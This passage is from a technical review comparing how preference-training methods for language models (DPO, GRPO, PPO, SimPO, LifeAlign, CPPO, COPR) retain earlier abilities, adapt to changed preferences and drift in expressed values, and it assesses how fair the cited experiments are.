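1. It breaks the update into components and drops the smallest, keeping 90% of the total squared size.
2. It splits the remainder into a part that lies along the directions of earlier updates and a part at right angles to them.
3. It halves the first part, keeps the second in full, and adds the result to the model.

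For example, if earlier updates all lay along the first axis, the method would change an update of (3, 4) to (1.5, 4). Li and colleagues treat the part along earlier directions as conflict, but the method halves that part even when it would strengthen an old preference.

LifeAlign tests its method on six tasks in sequence, including general chat, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthful answers. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the method's average score from a language-model judge after the last task was 57.4%, compared with 49.1% for ordinary replay and 57.0% for training on all six tasks together. Backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones, was +1.3 points for LifeAlign and −6.7 for replay. LifeAlign's lead over replay was 3.5 points on a Llama model but only 0.7 on a Mistral model, so much of the benefit depends on the starting model.

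Adding memory consolidation to ordinary replay raised the score to 55.6%, compared with 51.8% from adding only the new loss. The reason is less clear. Bhandari and colleagues found that the LoRA update from a second preference was already almost at right angles to the weights from the first. If that also holds here, halving the overlap removes almost nothing, so the benefit must come mainly from dropping the small components.

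The experiment also doesn't separate forgetting caused by DPO from forgetting caused by the supervised fine-tuning that precedes it in every task, at a learning rate 20 times higher. Fine-tuning may have caused much of the forgetting, especially since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that it causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, mainly because it does not train on the model's own answers.

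CPPO scored 46.1% in Li and colleagues' comparison. However, they describe the same fine-tuning and DPO stages for every method and do not mention a reward model for CPPO, so the result is not a reliable test of the reward-model approach.

### Preferences that should not last

The three methods would respond differently if a new stage reversed an old preference. CPPO lowers the retention weight of any answer that the policy often writes and the new reward model scores poorly. It would therefore stop preserving an outdated answer fairly quickly, provided that the policy writes that answer in response to the new prompts. COPR would keep training the policy towards the old target as long as the old pair stayed in its store.

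LifeAlign would counteract the change most actively, because its loss treats a replaced preference like a forgotten one. If new labels move the margin on a stored pair from 2 to −2, the added factor in the loss rises from 0.014 to 0.78. The outdated label therefore has about 55 times as much weight once the model has learned the new preference.

None of the test sequences contains such a reversal. Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO by citing changes in public views and government policy during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their two tasks were to summarise posts from different Reddit forums.

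Developers who use COPR or LifeAlign could handle reversals by asking people to relabel the stored pairs before each stage and removing those that no longer reflect current preferences. The store is small, so this would take much less work than relabelling all the training data. In COPR's question-answering task, 5% of the training data is 1,760 examples.

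## Whether reward-based training adapts better and forgets less

Reinforcement learning is often thought to train a model on something new without erasing what it learned before. In the sequential experiments, a second round of DPO often lowered accuracy on the first preference. If reward-model RLHF forgets less, it could suit repeated updates better than DPO. But a model that forgets less may also keep outdated preferences, so retention and adaptation need separate tests.

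### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

The best-known evidence on retention comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO. They compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

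To look for the cause, they needed a task small enough to train to completion many times. They took a small image network that could classify both handwritten digits and clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an image of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so the network could assign many different sets of probabilities to the digits and still score perfectly.

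The best predictor of forgetting was

average over new-task inputs of KL( π₀ ‖ π ),

where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. This version of the KL divergence averages over the starting model's answers, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The divergence in the other direction explained 93%, the size of the weight changes 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations 52% to 55%. For the language models, the main predictor explained 71%. Developers can calculate it without any data from the old tasks, which makes it practical to monitor.

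Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated the divergence directly. For the digit task, they fine-tuned a network on the correct labels calculated to move it least, and it forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that the answers a model learns from matter more than the algorithm.

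### Why fresh answers move a model less

Suppose a starting model gives one correct answer, A, 40% of the time, another correct answer, B, 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 50%. If it samples its own answers and learns only from the correct ones, it ends up writing A 80% of the time and B 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other always-correct policy has a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the new policy's answers. Here the divergence is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. A model fine-tuned on answers from a teacher that always writes B is also always correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30.

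They extend the proof to policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family that includes GRPO, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also concerns the direction of KL divergence that was a slightly weaker predictor of forgetting. The proof explains why reinforcement learning might stay close to the starting model, but the evidence that it does so in practice comes from experiments.

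Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses newly generated answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained the language model on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| | Fresh answers from the current model | Fixed answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |
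| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |

The 1–0 Reinforce method samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. It retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. At the same score on the chemistry questions, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO had also moved less from the starting model than the other two methods. The differences therefore depended largely on whether the answers came from the current model, and little on whether the method also learned from wrong answers.

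SimPO is the most similar of the four to DPO, because it also compares a fixed chosen answer with a fixed rejected one. If DPO behaves the same way, its rejected answers will not protect it from forgetting. But DPO measures every change against the starting model, while SimPO has no reference model. DPO's pairs also sometimes contain the starting model's own answers, while the rejected answers in this experiment came from another model. The experiment did not test DPO, but it gives reason to suspect that DPO forgets more than GRPO.

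### A weaker relationship in other experiments

*Retaining by Doing* independently reached the same conclusion about fresh answers. Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown arithmetic puzzles, then tested on the other tasks as well as competition mathematics and safety. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25.5 points on Countdown from supervised fine-tuning but lost an average of 36.4 points elsewhere. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing.

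Chat quality, which depends most on earlier preference training, followed the same pattern. The original Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After GRPO on each of the three tasks, it won between 41.2% and 43.1%. After fine-tuning, it won 23.5%, 11.6% and, for Countdown, 0%.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. When the model had written the training answers mattered more. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the forgetting without generating new answers at every step.

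The two studies disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation was only 0.52 across 18 combinations of model, task and method. Among the 12 fine-tuned models it was 0.37, so much of the overall figure reflects the difference between fine-tuning and GRPO. Large exceptions include a Qwen model fine-tuned on its own general-knowledge answers, which lost 14.0 points on other tasks with a divergence of 3.0, and a Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO, which lost none with a divergence of 70.6.

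These exceptions compare different models and tasks, and the researchers estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. The measure may still work as a warning within a single training run, but it is a poor basis for comparing runs on different tasks, and a developer could not set one safe limit for all of them.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simplified simulation in the same study, it preserved old behaviour when the new target was near something the starting model already did, but it began to cause forgetting as the target moved further away. A complete reversal of preference may be such a distant target.

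### From checkable answers to a learned reward

Both studies used rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Unlike a learned reward model, such a reward stays accurate however far the policy moves and gives all correct answers the same score.

The example with answers A and B shows why equal treatment of correct answers matters. Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.0, B at 1.1 and wrong answers at 0. The extra 0.1 might reflect a real preference or an error that favours longer text. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always writes B, and its divergence is 2.30, the same as that of the model fine-tuned on the teacher. With a penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy writes A about 60% of the time and B 40%, with a divergence of 0.80.

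With checkable rewards, the policy can't raise its reward any further once every answer is correct. A learned reward almost always scores some good answers above others, so the policy can keep raising its reward by moving further from the starting model. The KL penalty hardly affected forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, but it should therefore matter much more in reward-model RLHF. In this example, perfectly trained DPO would end at the same policy as RLHF, with a divergence of 0.80, so any difference in forgetting must come from imperfect training.

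Neither study tested online DPO, but their results suggest that it would share most of the benefit. Two methods much simpler than GRPO retained old abilities well once they used fresh answers, so the benefit does not depend on GRPO's loss. However, DPO can still lower the probability of both answers in a pair, though sampling again in later rounds should limit the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that they did not study online methods that learn from slightly outdated answers, which include many practical versions of online DPO.

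### DPO compared with instruction fine-tuning

Direct evidence on DPO shows that methods that train on fixed answers differ in the forgetting they cause. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters to legal or medical work, using DPO, supervised fine-tuning on instructions, or both in sequence. They tested the models on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge and reasoning, default behaviour such as refusals and answer length, and instruction and format following. They report each score as a percentage change from the original model's score.

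Fine-tuning caused the most forgetting in every group of abilities. The ordinary runs differed in their data and learning rates, so Thede and colleagues also ran a comparison that matched the number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. In that comparison, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with fine-tuning.

Learning less does not by itself explain why DPO forgot less. On a test of legal reasoning, scores rose by an average of 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with fine-tuning. For medical advice, a judge preferred the DPO models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 89% of comparisons, against 9% to 42% for the fine-tuned models. That test favours DPO because DPO's training pairs came from the same kind of data, and fine-tuning did better on some medical classification tasks. These scores all come from the main runs, not the matched one.

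Although the average loss was small, DPO reduced performance in other languages by around 9% in some model families, and Llama models became 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. A developer who tested only general knowledge would miss both losses.

DPO could also repair damage from earlier training. Fine-tuning on legal data lowered the Llama models' instruction-following score by 13.5%, and a DPO stage afterwards reduced the drop to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues caution that such a recovery may be superficial; for instance, a model might regain coverage of a topic by padding its answers.

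DPO's low rate of forgetting is hard to reconcile with SimPO's poor result on the chemistry questions. The reference model is one possible reason. The data may be another, since 60% of the preference pairs in the main runs covered general subjects and may have refreshed old abilities. The learning rate was also very low, at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Measuring the KL divergence of the DPO models would help. If it was small, their low rate of forgetting would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' account even though the answers were fixed.

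Thede and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of GRPO with a learned reward model, which is more relevant to RLHF than their experiments with checkable answers. They trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on about 41,000 legal examples. The models lost about 4% on average, which the researchers describe as comparable to DPO. The Llama model lost more on instruction following and output format. DPO may have had an advantage because it used about 126,000 pairs, most of them on general subjects, but the test provides no evidence that reinforcement learning retains more than DPO when the reward is learned.

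### How far preference training moves expressed values

Retention is only useful if the model can still change when it should. *Value Drifts* measures changes in models' stances with 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Drift is the change in the average probability of a stance.

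The researchers first trained models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where the chosen and rejected answers usually differ in style but take similar stances. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, but on climate change, UltraFeedback training raised support by 20 percentage points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, while DPO raised opposition by 10.

They then created pairs with a strong contrast by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting answer was always chosen in some runs, and the opposing answer in others. Training started from models fine-tuned on either WildChat, a set of real conversations whose answers on these topics were mostly neutral, or Alpaca, a synthetic set whose answers were mostly supportive.

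The table shows the favoured stance's average gain across the 11 topics, in percentage points. *Value Drifts* prints identical figures for the Llama and Qwen models that started from Alpaca, probably by mistake, so the table lists them once.

| Starting model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Oppose | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
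| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Oppose | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | 36 | 27 | 2 |
| Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |

The WildChat runs show the pattern described earlier, with large shifts under DPO and almost none under PPO. But in the runs that started from Alpaca, PPO shifted the model further than DPO did when the pairs favoured opposition, and did so on 8 of the 11 topics. PPO can therefore reverse a model's usual stance, even with the KL penalty.

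The starting model's neutrality may explain the difference. The WildChat models seldom take sides, so their answers rarely contained a stance for PPO to reinforce. Their reward model was also trained on supporting and opposing answers, so it had little basis for scoring neutral ones. The researchers did not test this explanation.

A simpler explanation for DPO's lead may be its learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. All three methods made three passes through the pairs, so DPO had far more opportunity to change the model. The researchers also report that a larger β increased drift under DPO, which is puzzling because in theory a larger β penalises drift more heavily. This may mean that the models were still far from the optimum when training stopped.

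Even taken at face value, a large drift is not necessarily good adaptation. After a real change in opinion, a developer would want the model to match the new balance of views and keep its stance on everything else. The synthetic pairs always favoured one side, so they rewarded the largest possible shift.

### Which comparisons are fair

None of these comparisons meets all five conditions for a fair test of the two approaches. Such a test would use the same preference data, starting model and amount of computation for both. It would also use a learned reward and measure what the model had forgotten.

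| Comparison | Data | Starting model | Training effort | Reward for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues: GRPO, SimPO and fine-tuning | Same prompts, different answers | Same | Many settings for the main methods, computation not equal | Checkable |
| *Retaining by Doing*: GRPO and fine-tuning | Same prompts, different answers | Same | Usually two passes each, computation not equal | Checkable |
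| Thede and colleagues: DPO and fine-tuning | Same size and mix of subjects | Same | Same learning rate and batch size | None |
| Thede and colleagues: GRPO and DPO | Different | Same | Not matched | Learned |
| *Value Drifts*: PPO, DPO and SimPO | Same pairs | Same | Same number of passes, different learning rates | Learned |

Equal computation is the hardest condition to meet. In *Retaining by Doing*, GRPO generated five new answers to each prompt, while ordinary fine-tuning reused recorded ones, so two passes through the prompts took much more computation with GRPO. With the same amount of computation, DPO could train on more pairs, replay old ones or generate some new answers from the model being trained.

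*Value Drifts* comes closest to comparing the methods on equal data, because it trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO. It found no loss of general abilities after supervised fine-tuning, but it compared the preference methods only on stances. Testing those models on the *CapTrack* benchmarks would show what they forgot under each method, although DPO would first need retraining at several learning rates so that it could be compared with PPO at the same amount of drift.

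Another study could add a test of old abilities to the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, which separated the effect of the loss from that of fresh answers. This would show whether online DPO retains as much as GRPO when a learned reward model judges the answers.
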